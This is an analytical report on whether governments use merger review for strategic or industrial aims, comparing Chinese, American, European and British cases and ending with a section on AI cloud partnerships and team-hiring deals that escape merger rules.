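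Statistical significance makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not reveal the authority's motive. Suppose the authority ignores technology entirely and imposes conditions on one in ten mergers in concentrated markets and on none elsewhere:

| | Mergers | In concentrated markets | With conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Everything else | 800 | 100 | 10 |

Technology deals account for a fifth of the mergers and half of the conditions, again 2.5 times the expected rate. So an authority with no strategic aims could produce Paknia's ratio. To separate strategic aims from competition concerns, a researcher would have to compare technology deals with other deals that had similar market shares in China. Paknia reasonably concludes that competition analysis and political economy are "difficult to disentangle".

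### Foreign companies, food and minerals

Foreign companies also appear unusually often in the mergers that China blocks or clears with conditions. According to Emch, about 80% of these decisions concerned mergers with only foreign parties. Such mergers made up 31.4% of unconditional clearances in the first half of 2026, according to *上半年中国官方无条件批准经营者集中案件283件* (吴, 2026).

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the two percentages cover different periods. Mergers between Chinese companies became the majority only around 2020, so foreign companies made up more of the caseload in earlier years. For a long time, many Chinese internet companies also failed to file their mergers. Multinationals that have to file in China are probably also larger on average than the domestic companies that file.

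Emch's figures on market share support the competition explanation. About 90% of adverse decisions involved companies with shares above 35%, a level at which SAMR's guidelines call for close attention. Emch concludes that SAMR generally intervenes at similar market shares to authorities elsewhere, but at lower shares in some industries, such as food and minerals.

In those industries, the case for strategic use is stronger. In 2013, the Ministry of Commerce imposed conditions on the Japanese trading company Marubeni's purchase of the grain trader Gavilon, although Emch estimates that the companies' combined share of China's soybean imports was below 18.6%. In the Bunge/Viterra grain merger of 2025, the shares were between 20% and 40%, depending on the crop. Regulators counted only imports in both cases, which raised the shares.

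SAMR defined the market in the same way for a lithium joint venture between the Chilean companies Codelco and SQM. SQM supplied about half of China's imported lithium carbonate, while Codelco seemed to have mining rights but no sales yet. For ten years, the venture must supply Chinese customers with minimum annual volumes and use its best efforts to keep supplying them during major disruptions. Gibson Dunn's lawyers point out that these terms protect Chinese battery makers. The harm to competition was less obvious than in most chip cases, but China's interest in secure supplies was just as strong.

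### The view from Skadden

Foster and Chan (2025), both lawyers at the American firm Skadden, take a position between the two camps in *China Merger Control Process Should Remain Navigable Even if Tensions Rise*. They expected SAMR to keep approving most deals unconditionally and to use its power "surgically and strategically" in the few that touched China's economic or national security. In their account, China tried to slow American deals broadly during the first Trump administration, then learned to focus on the most sensitive ones because a broad campaign would damage its reputation for welcoming trade.

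They also write that strategic concerns enter a review when SAMR consults customers, Chinese competitors, industry associations and powerful government agencies. A competitor that wants better access to a foreign product can ask for it then. China cleared Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision unconditionally, while Western authorities took longer. This fits their theory because games were not a strategic industry. They note that SAMR approved the chip company Broadcom's purchase of VMware shortly after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Foster and Zhu, writing from the same firm later in 2025, say the fast procedure remains open to American buyers whose deals raise no competition or industrial policy issues.

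Foster and Chan wrote before Trump's second term began, so the decisions of 2025 are a small test of their view. They listed semiconductors, AI, rare earths, information technology and telecoms, and agriculture among the sensitive industries. Three of that year's five conditional clearances were in those industries. A fourth, in lithium, was close to them, and the fifth, in air cargo, was not on the list. Their forecast did fairly well, but the list was broad, and someone who looked only for concentrated markets might have chosen many of the same industries.

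Their view fits the record better than either the belief that politics drives Chinese merger review in general or the belief that politics has no influence on it. It is also harder to disprove, because people can call almost any deal strategic after SAMR intervenes in it.

### What the record leaves out

The statistics on adverse decisions omit some of the most suspicious cases, such as the abandoned purchases of NXP and Tower. Leaving out abandoned deals also distorts the average review time. If the six conditional chip reviews of 2016–2020 averaged 230 days, adding one abandoned review of 500 days would raise the average to 269.

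Withdrawn filings outnumber adverse decisions. In the first half of 2024, companies withdrew 14 filings, according to Zhan and Song (2024), while SAMR imposed conditions once. Companies withdrew 13 in 2025, according to Chambers, and 12 in the first half of 2026. Many of these deals probably collapsed over price or financing. But if SAMR's demands caused even three or four withdrawals a year, counting those would raise the number of interventions in a typical year by half or more.

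A low intervention rate is ambiguous because nobody can count the mergers that companies never attempted, expecting trouble in China. If companies came to fear SAMR more, they would drop their riskiest deals or offer concessions early, and the number of adverse decisions might fall.

Unconditional clearances can also serve industrial policy. In August 2026, SAMR publicised six approvals, five of them unconditional, that it said would help to curb cutthroat competition in Chinese industry. *China merger reviews show new focus on curbing cutthroat rivalry* (Li, 2026) describes this as a new use of merger review. According to Xinhua, SAMR praised a merger of two solar companies for reducing wasteful supply and a car-parts venture for helping the industry break a foreign technology blockade. SAMR might well have cleared these deals on competition grounds alone, but its praise shows that officials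 consider industrial aims in merger cases.

### Comparing authorities on the same merger

A stronger test compares what several authorities did with the same merger. The companies, products and worldwide market shares are then the same, so a difference in outcome must come from local conditions, the law or the authorities' aims. Huang and Deng (2017), in *Convergence with Chinese Characteristics?*, did this for all 28 mergers on which China had imposed conditions by the end of 2016. Eight apparently did not have to be filed in the United States or the European Union. The remaining 20 compared as follows:

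| Chinese conditions compared with American and European ones | Mergers |
|---|---|
| China alone imposed conditions | 7 |
| China's were stricter or broader | 4 |
| Similar | 3 |
| Different in kind | 3 |
| China's were less strict or narrower | 3 |

China was thus stricter in 11 of 20 mergers. In the seven where it acted alone, it was always the last to finish its review and chose promises about behaviour, such as supplying Chinese customers or licensing patents on fair terms. Huang and Deng doubt that differences between markets fully explain the results. When the mining companies Glencore and Xstrata merged, their combined market shares ranged from only 6.8% to 17.9%, yet China required the sale of a copper mine in Peru, which Chinese companies bought. Overall, though, Huang and Deng saw the three systems becoming more alike.

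*Evidencing the Goals of Competition Law in the People's Republic of China* (Furse 2018) examines eight mergers from 2013 to 2016 in more depth and finds China more restrictive in all but one. The most telling evidence is the regulators' reasoning about Microsoft's purchase of Nokia's phone business. The European Commission considered whether Microsoft would use its patents against other phone makers and explained why it would not. The Chinese ministry cited China's "special circumstances" without explaining them, and imposed conditions even on the part of Nokia that Microsoft was not buying. Furse concludes that the admittedly limited evidence points to policy goals beyond economic efficiency.

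The two studies disagree about NXP's purchase of the chipmaker Freescale, in which all three authorities accepted the sale of the same business to a Chinese state-controlled investor. Huang and Deng class the conditions as the same, while Furse's total implies that China was stricter.

Both studies also share a bias, because they include only mergers on which China imposed conditions. Suppose two equally strict authorities each impose conditions on 20 of 100 mergers, and 12 of those mergers are the same. A researcher who starts with the first authority's 20 will find that the second cleared 8 of them without conditions, and may conclude that the first is stricter. Starting with the second authority's 20 would give the opposite result. This bias could partly explain the seven mergers in which China acted alone. Such samples also exclude mergers like Microsoft's purchase of Activision, which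 troubled Western authorities more than SAMR. The bias does not explain why China's extra conditions so often favoured Chinese buyers, although the OECD notes that each authority has to protect its own consumers.

Both studies end in 2016, before SAMR took over and before American export controls on advanced chips gave China a new reason to worry about supply. The later cases in this report fit the earlier pattern, including SK hynix's purchase of Intel's memory business, which the European Commission cleared without conditions. But this report includes them because they were notable, so they may not be typical. A better study would start with every merger filed in China, Europe and the United States, including those that all three cleared. Researchers have used the wider record in a similar way to test EU merger review for protectionism. The study would then compare mergers with similar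 Chinese market shares and check whether the authorities' decisions differed more when trade relations worsened.

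## Strategic merger decisions in the United States, the European Union and Britain

American, European and British politicians have also tried to influence merger reviews for reasons other than competition. They have mostly wanted deals approved, whereas China is usually suspected of delaying deals or attaching conditions to them. The same test of strategic use applies to both kinds of intervention.

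### Nvidia and Arm

In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British processor designer, from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its designs to other companies instead of making chips itself, and those companies pay it a royalty on each chip they sell. Nearly all smartphones used Arm designs, and cloud companies were starting to use them in data centres. Many of the companies that depended on Arm competed with Nvidia.

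In December 2021, after a unanimous vote, the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm. It argued that Nvidia would use Arm to weaken rivals in three markets: driver-assistance chips for cars, networking processors for data centres, and Arm-based processors for cloud companies. The FTC said Nvidia could give rivals new designs late, offer them worse technical support, and see the confidential plans they shared with Arm to use its designs.

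An example with invented numbers shows why Nvidia might have wanted to withhold Arm's latest designs from rivals. Suppose a rival pays Arm a $20 royalty on each server chip it sells, and Nvidia makes a $500 profit on each of its own competing chips. If Nvidia owned Arm and withheld the latest design, it would lose $20 for each chip the rival failed to sell. It would still come out ahead if more than 4% of the lost customers switched to Nvidia, because 4% of $500 is $20. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs openly, but an authority would have struggled to check whether every licensee was getting equally good support.

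In April 2021, Oliver Dowden, the British minister responsible for digital policy, issued a public-interest intervention notice on Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm. He cited national security, which was then still a permitted ground for such notices. The Competition and Markets Authority reported serious competition concerns that summer. In November, Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered an in-depth investigation of both competition and security. The European Commission had opened its own in-depth review in October, and China had not approved the deal.

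Nvidia and SoftBank gave up in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges. SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

Britain openly intervened on security grounds, as the law allowed. The deal collapsed before ministers had to make a decision, so nobody knows whether they would have blocked it. The American lawsuit is hard to explain as strategic. A government using merger review to strengthen its position in chips would presumably have welcomed an American company's purchase of the world's most widely used processor designs, but the FTC opposed it, with concerns similar to those of the European and British authorities.

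China had a clearer strategic reason to object, because American export controls could have applied more easily to Arm's designs under an American owner. But China's regulator, SAMR, never published a decision, and it did not need to because the deal already faced a trial in the United States.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American maker of servers and networking equipment, agreed to buy its competitor Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The European Commission and the CMA cleared the deal without conditions that August. The US Department of Justice sued to stop it in January 2025, shortly after President Trump returned to office, and settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

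Outsiders know an unusual amount about that settlement because a group of states challenged it and obtained internal documents and testimony. Judge P. Casey Pitts summarises that evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

The lawsuit concerned wireless networks for large organisations. HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest suppliers in the United States, and together with Cisco, the market leader, they held more than 70% of the market. Juniper had grown quickly by using machine learning to find faults in customers' networks. The government's expert calculated that the merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 343, to 3,874. Under American guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800.

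In May 2025, officials in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division asked HPE to sell the part of Juniper that supplies networks, including wireless ones, to offices and campuses. HPE refused and offered to license some of Juniper's software instead. It had hired three advisers with connections to the administration, one of whom focused on the CIA and the Defense Department. On 21 May, he and HPE's chief operating officer met the CIA's deputy director and a senior Pentagon official.

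HPE argued that consolidation would create a national champion and strengthen American security. Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division, disagreed at a meeting on 5 June. HPE then appealed to the department's senior leaders, who settled with the company on 27 June. Axios reported the following month that intelligence officials had pressed the department to settle. They reportedly argued that a stronger HPE would help counter Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Pitts's ruling describes the meetings and the security argument but does not mention Huawei.

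Under the settlement, HPE must license the source code of Juniper's fault-finding software and sell Instant On, a business aimed mainly at smaller companies. An economist working for the states put Instant On's share of the market at issue in the lawsuit at 0.1%.

HPE had also offered promises unrelated to wireless networks. Its "Invest in America" plan included $70 billion of investment over five years, a larger factory in Wisconsin and grants for engineering courses. One draft made commitments on visas and American jobs "material terms of the settlement". The department left the plan out of the settlement, and HPE says there was no side deal. If the department had included the plan, the settlement would have been a more open use of merger review for industrial policy than most of SAMR's published conditions are.

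HPE clearly made security part of its case to the senior officials who settled. Competition analysis may still explain the outcome, because the government might have lost at trial. The merged company's share of about 27% was below the 30% at which American courts generally presume a merger illegal. Staff may even have advised against suing, according to the ruling. Senior officials could have judged the odds of winning differently from the lawyers who were preparing for trial.

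The settlement may have been a favour to a well-connected company rather than a strategic decision. Roger Alford, one of Slater's deputies, said that the department was resolving cases "based on political connections, not the legal merits". The department fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, in July 2025 for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he had heard the firings were punishment for objecting to the settlement. If Alford is right about the department's motives, it may have cited national security mainly because that was a more respectable reason to give.

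The settlement went to Pitts because of the Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after accusations that the conglomerate ITT had offered to help pay for a Republican convention in exchange for a merger settlement. Under the act, the Justice Department can settle a merger lawsuit by court order only if a judge finds the settlement is in the public interest. Pitts found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials and that the department should have disclosed the other remedies it had considered.

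Pitts nevertheless approved the settlement in August 2026. If he had refused, the department could have dropped the lawsuit, and he could not have stopped the merger from standing without conditions. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts wondered whether the act still had any practical effect. It may still have some, since the states' intervention under the act revealed to the public that senior officials had overruled the Antitrust Division. The states can also still bring their own case against the merger.

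### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

American officials have also used fear of Huawei to stop a deal, but through investment security review. In November 2017, the chip company Broadcom, then based in Singapore, launched a hostile bid for Qualcomm that was eventually worth about $117 billion. CFIUS worried that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending to raise short-term profits, and so help Huawei lead in 5G, the mobile network technology then in development. President Trump prohibited the takeover on 12 March 2018.

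A competition authority can consider lost research too, but an American one would have had to persuade a judge that weaker competition would cause the loss. Trump had to cite credible evidence of a threat to national security, but he did not have to prove the threat in court, because courts cannot review the president's finding.

The power covers only foreign buyers, and Broadcom was already moving its legal home to the United States when Trump acted. HPE and Juniper were both American, so CFIUS had no role in their merger. Security officials who cared about the outcome had to make their case to the Justice Department.

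### Siemens and Alstom

In 2017, the German engineering company Siemens and the French train maker Alstom agreed to combine their rail businesses. The French and German governments supported the merger because they wanted a European champion that could compete with CRRC, a Chinese state-owned company and the world's largest train maker.

The European Commission prohibited the deal in February 2019. It found that the merger would harm competition in railway signalling and very high-speed trains, and that the companies' offer to sell some businesses would not solve the problem. It also thought China's CRRC was highly unlikely to put serious pressure on the two companies in Europe's high-speed market in the foreseeable future.

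This is strong evidence that the Commission does not simply do what the largest member states want, but it lost political support over the prohibition. The French and German economy ministers soon proposed letting national governments override some merger decisions, though the Union never adopted the idea. David Cardwell, a Baker Botts lawyer quoted in Mergermarket's *Trade tensions, protectionism a rising trend in global merger control regimes* (2025), said the case led to a more serious debate about defending European companies against Chinese competitors.

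### Is EU merger review protectionist?

American politicians have long made the opposite accusation, that the Commission protects European companies from foreign ones. In 2001, the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, a merger of two American companies that the US Justice Department had approved. The US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, called the decision "off the wall".

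*Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) tested this accusation on more than 5,000 cases, covering the mergers reported to the Commission from 1990 to 2014. Previous studies had covered between 96 and 245. The paper examined whether the Commission intervened more often, or more extensively, when a company from outside the Union bought a European one.

The European Commission was no more likely to challenge deals with foreign buyers than other deals, and if anything was less likely to. According to the paper, protectionism may occasionally play a part but does not systematically affect outcomes.

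Some earlier research had suggested the opposite. It compared the Commission's decisions with share price movements, and found the Commission harsher towards foreign buyers when news of a deal lowered European competitors' share prices. A fall suggests that investors expected the merged company to compete harder, which would be good for customers, so opposing such a deal looks protectionist. But this method depends on investors correctly predicting a merger's effects, and the samples were small.

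The larger study is the best available evidence on how the Commission generally behaves, but like the Chinese statistics, it could easily miss a few strategic decisions. Suppose the Commission reviewed 1,000 deals with foreign buyers and had good competition grounds to challenge 50. If it challenged 5 more for political reasons, the challenge rate would rise from 5% to 5.5%. Chance alone would typically move the number of challenges by about 7 either way, so a statistical test could not reliably detect the extra 5.

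It is also unclear whether an unbiased authority would challenge foreign and European buyers at the same rate. A foreign buyer may have fewer sales in Europe than a European buyer and so overlap less with the company it is buying. If so, an unbiased authority would challenge foreign buyers less often, and there could be some bias against them even if the rates were equal.

The frequency of intervention does little to distinguish the European Commission from China's merger authority. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), the Commission has cleared 95% of mergers without conditions over the past ten years. China clears about 99%, but the figure for cases outside its simple procedure was about 96% in 2016–2020.

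### The new European guidelines

Supporters of European champions have since won some of what they wanted. On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals notified from January 2027. The changes draw partly on the 2024 reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Germany and France pushed for the changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026).

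The guidelines explain when the Commission may regard a merger that makes a company larger as good for competition, and how companies can use gains in innovation and investment to defend a merger, even if customers would wait longer for the benefits. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that an "Innovation Shield" gives more legal certainty to harmless deals involving start-ups or research projects, and that the Commission will also treat resilience, including secure supplies, as a factor in competition.

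Some changes make the rules stricter. For the first time, the guidelines cover "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a smaller one to shut down a competing product.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the reform would help European companies become "global champions". Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that it was not a "blank cheque" for creating oligopolies or monopolies, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026).

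Ribera's description is closer to the law, because guidelines cannot change the legal test in the merger regulation. Linklaters' *The proposed refresh of EU merger control*, which analyses the April 2026 draft, explains that resilience and innovation count only "to the extent they are relevant for the competitive process". A company could defend a merger by arguing, for example, that customers benefit from a second reliable source of a component, but not just by saying that Europe needs a large chip company.

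Siemens and Alstom would therefore have had more opportunity to argue for the benefits of scale, but approval would probably not have been much more likely. The Commission had found that railway customers would lose one of their main suppliers, and the benefits of scale would have had to outweigh that loss.

The larger effect may be on close cases, where officials must weigh a likely price increase against uncertain future investment. A sympathetic official could give the investment more weight without breaking any rule. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), a blog post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised companies' profit margins. If this is right, the Commission should be sceptical when companies promise that a merger will lead to more research.

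The new guidelines also address governments that want to stop a merger. According to the law firm Ashurst, the draft gave the first specific guidance on how member states may use their power under Article 21 to block a deal or impose conditions on it. In 2025, Italy used its national security powers to impose conditions on the bank UniCredit's bid for a competitor, Banco BPM. The Commission told Italy that the conditions might breach EU law, but UniCredit still dropped the bid. So European governments sometimes obstruct mergers too, mostly through national powers outside merger review.

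### Britain's growth instructions

Britain's government has put more direct pressure on its competition authority, the CMA. In 2023, the CMA angered Microsoft by blocking its purchase of the games company Activision, before approving a revised version. In January 2025, ministers removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. According to CMS's *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes*, the removal came amid concerns that the CMA intervened too much and gave too little attention to economic growth.

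In May 2025, the British government issued its final "strategic steer", setting out what it expects of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The government made growth the overriding aim and asked the CMA not to duplicate the work of foreign authorities on international markets when they are already dealing with the problem effectively. The steer does not bind the CMA in individual cases, and the legal test for a merger has not changed.

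The CMA now concentrates on deals with a specific effect on Britain and is more willing to accept merging companies' promises about how they will behave. Linklaters found that the CMA intervened in 30% of in-depth reviews between January 2024 and mid-November 2025, compared with 54% from 2020 to 2024.

The steer cannot have caused all of that fall. The later period began more than a year before the government issued the steer, and both periods include 2024. The CMA also opens only a few in-depth reviews a year, so two or three cases can change the percentage considerably. The steer may have had more effect on deals that the CMA chose not to investigate, which these figures do not count.

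The government also plans to change who makes the CMA's final decisions after in-depth reviews. Panels of outside experts have made these decisions, but a bill announced in May 2026 would give the CMA's board a role in them (Menon, 2026, *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*). A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* warns that the CMA could become less independent of the government, which had removed its chair a year before proposing the change.

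A separate proposal would limit which mergers the CMA can review. At present, it can examine a merger if the companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in Britain, and it has considerable freedom in how it measures that share. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, this test gave the CMA authority over more than three-quarters of its initial reviews in the last three years. The government wants to restrict the CMA to six measures, such as value, quantity and number of workers. That could matter for AI companies with important technology but small British sales.

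Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* argues that the reforms will make reviews more predictable without greatly reducing the risk of intervention. That is plausible for mergers that clearly harm British customers, but companies have more reason to expect the CMA to stay out of a global technology deal that US and EU regulators are already reviewing.

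The test of strategic use is difficult to apply to British policy. The government openly states an industrial aim, but its steer covers all mergers, and a decision not to investigate a merger leaves little evidence of the reasons. A competition authority could also reasonably save its staff for cases in which no other authority will protect British customers.

### The argument that companies must merge to compete with China

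HPE's security argument and the case for the Siemens/Alstom merger both relied on competition with China. In *Mergers, Antitrust and the China Card*, the American competition-law scholar Fox (2023) warns authorities to be suspicious of such arguments. She examines two American cases in which companies used the China argument and won, and Siemens/Alstom, in which the Commission rejected it. She worries that the argument can distract officials from companies that are gaining market power, and that weaker competition enforcement may not help a country compete internationally.

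A merger that raises prices slightly could be worthwhile if it keeps a domestic supplier in business. Competition authorities usually look only a few years ahead, while trains and telecoms networks stay in use for decades. A company that the Chinese government subsidises for long enough can sell below cost until foreign competitors close, and an authority cannot bring them back. Dependence on Chinese equipment also creates security risks for a whole country, which individual buyers have little reason to consider when comparing prices.

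This reply depends on how much the merger improves a domestic supplier's chance of survival. Suppose the merger costs customers $100 million a year in higher prices, and keeping the supplier is worth $2 billion a year to the country. The merger is worthwhile only if it raises the supplier's chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. The companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate this increase, and a competition authority has no good way to check their estimate.

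Other policies may also protect the supplier with less harm to competition. The United States already kept Huawei out of most of its networks before HPE bought Juniper, so the security case for the merger had to rest mainly on sales abroad or on the company's long-term strength. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argued in its comments on the settlement that the merger would make the country less secure by leaving it with fewer suppliers.

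Europe found another way to deal with CRRC through a regulation that took effect in 2023, which lets the Commission investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition in the Union. In February 2024, the Commission opened an investigation of a CRRC subsidiary's bid to sell trains to Bulgaria, and the subsidiary withdrew the bid the next month. Alstom bought the train business of the Canadian company Bombardier in 2021, after agreeing to sell some assets. That purchase suggests that Alstom benefited from becoming larger, though it did not have to merge with Siemens to do so.

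These examples support Fox's caution, but they do not show that the China argument is always wrong. The argument would be strongest when few countries can make a product and the domestic companies making it are losing money and are each too small to pay for the next generation of technology. Even then, the companies should have to explain why subsidies, purchasing rules or a joint research project would not work.

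### Why Western pressure favours clearance

Western merger decisions differ from China's partly because Western governments more often review mergers among their own companies, which want approval and have access to ministers. Many of China's best-known cases involve foreign companies whose products Chinese customers need. China gains little from approving such a merger quickly and may gain a lot from a promise to keep supplying those customers.

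An American agency needs a court order to block a merger but not to drop its lawsuit against one, so American courts are a much stronger check on political pressure to block a merger than on political pressure to allow it.

| | Reasons the authority publishes | Who can challenge the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | For conditions and prohibitions, sometimes with parts withheld | The companies, with no known success |
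| United States | In lawsuits and settlements, but seldom when an agency drops a case | The companies in court; states can bring their own lawsuits |
| European Union | For prohibitions, conditions and clearances | The companies, and competitors affected by a clearance |
| Britain | For the mergers it formally reviews | The companies and others affected, before a specialist tribunal |

The European system does most to restrain political pressure to approve or block mergers. A competitor that thinks the Commission approved a merger for political reasons can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and judges will compare the Commission's reasoning with the evidence. Nvidia could sue even after the Commission cleared its purchase of Run:ai. But such cases can take years, and by then the companies may have combined their staff and products.

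Western regulators do sometimes attach conditions to mergers for political reasons. In June 2025, the FTC let the advertising company Omnicom buy its competitor Interpublic on condition that the merged company did not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC presented this as a way to stop advertising companies from coordinating boycotts, while critics saw an attempt to help conservative media. The aim was domestic, but the method resembles SAMR's. The companies wanted to close their deal, and making a promise about future behaviour was easier than fighting the agency in court.

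## AI deals arranged so that merger review does not apply

Competition authorities can delay a deal or attach conditions to it only if the law treats it as a merger. Since 2019, large technology companies have obtained staff and technology from AI start-ups, and influence over them, through deals that often do not count as mergers. They have bought minority stakes, tied investments to long supply contracts, or hired a start-up's team and licensed its technology while leaving the company in place.

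### A stake paid for partly in computing

Frontier developers need billions of dollars, mostly to pay for computing. A cloud company can supply the money in return for shares and a promise that the developer will spend much of it on that company's cloud.

The FTC used its power to demand internal documents to study three of these partnerships. Two were with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one was with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The staff's findings appeared in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), along with these publicly reported figures:

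| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which an AI developer spends a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends all of it on the investor's cloud. If each dollar of computing costs the investor 60 cents to provide, the investor has spent $2.4 billion on a $4 billion stake. This is a bargain only if the investor could not have sold the same computing to someone else, and in 2023 it probably could have, because chips were scarce. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk.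 One cloud company wrote that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing or use it internally.

The cloud companies also obtained rights and information that ordinary investors and suppliers would lack. FTC staff withheld many names, but found that in at least one partnership:

- the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud
- the cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of the developer's models
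- engineers from one company worked inside the other
- the cloud company could see the developer's weekly revenue trends

In return, developers received discounted computing, technical help and access to the cloud companies' customers.

The staff worried mainly that cloud companies might keep scarce chips and engineers from other developers, that developers might find it too expensive to change cloud provider, and that cloud companies might use confidential information to compete with their own partners. Changing provider can be slow. OpenAI's public code suggests it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began.

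The FTC staff did not assess whether the partnerships were illegal or had harmed competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said in an agency press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) supported the report only in part. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair days later.

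Partnerships like these can fall outside the American filing rules, which cover purchases of voting shares and assets. FTC staff cite press reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. A contract to buy computing power transfers neither shares nor assets. The Clayton Act's ban on anticompetitive acquisitions is broader than the filing rules, so an agency could still sue over a purchase of non-voting shares, but the companies would not have to wait for approval first.

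### Microsoft, OpenAI and the test of material influence

A supply contract can also give a company influence over its customer, especially if the customer cannot switch to another supplier. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive supplier of computing. It also received a licence to OpenAI's technology, which was exclusive apart from OpenAI's own rights and some exceptions, including one for artificial general intelligence.

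British law distinguishes three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, lets a company affect another company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing plans. De facto control lets it determine that policy. The highest level is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a deal that first gives a company material influence or moves it up a level, if the businesses are also large enough in Britain.

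Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The CMA had seen no reason to review Microsoft's acquisition of that influence in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and it was too late to do so by the time the CMA investigated. The remaining question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

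The CMA began looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back at OpenAI. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have regained his job without Microsoft's support. But Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. The CMA called Microsoft influential in these events but not the driver of them.

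It then examined three sources of influence:

- **Money:** Microsoft was the largest investor but could not appoint a director, and OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a funding round with several other investors in October 2024.
- **Computing:** Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of supply. In January 2025, however, it gave up exclusivity over most new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, and let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX.
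- **Technology:** Microsoft's licence and consent rights affected OpenAI's commercial plans. One proposed collaboration with a company that competed with Microsoft did not go ahead, although OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple.

In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Because Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

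This approach favours companies that invest early. If Microsoft had first invested in 2023 and gained the same influence then, the CMA could have reviewed the deal, provided the businesses met its size tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. Under the British test, that would matter only if it helped Microsoft gain de facto control.

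The inquiry may still have affected the partnership. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that important terms changed during the 15 months it took. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. It also loosened its exclusivity less than two months before the decision. Both changes made a finding of control less likely, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to seek other suppliers because its demand for computing was growing so fast.

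Some critics saw a political motive for closing the case, including the campaign group Foxglove, which linked the decision to the government's replacement of the CMA's chair about six weeks earlier, according to heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI*. The changes to the partnership gave the CMA a legal reason for its decision, although it had no clear test for telling strong influence from control. The CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, said the outcome was not a "clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

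### A licence combined with hiring the team

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost the entire staff of Inflection, a developer with its own models and a chatbot called Pi. It did not buy the company. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the arrangement had several parts:

- job offers to Inflection's employees, including its founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan
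- a payment for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology
- a payment for Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring
- more credit for Inflection
- temporary technical help for Inflection from the people who had just left it

Microsoft argued that hiring Inflection's employees and licensing its technology were separate transactions of the kind any company might make. Employees had decided individually whether to accept Microsoft's offers, and Inflection kept its products and could license its technology to others.

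British merger law applies to an "enterprise", which means the activities of a business or part of them, so it can cover a deal in which the buyer does not acquire a company. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring engineers and buying licences separately, because the team arrived with shared knowledge, established projects and experience of working together. A team with the relevant knowledge could count as an enterprise by itself, since AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without people to develop it. Inflection needed to borrow back its former staff, which supports that reasoning.

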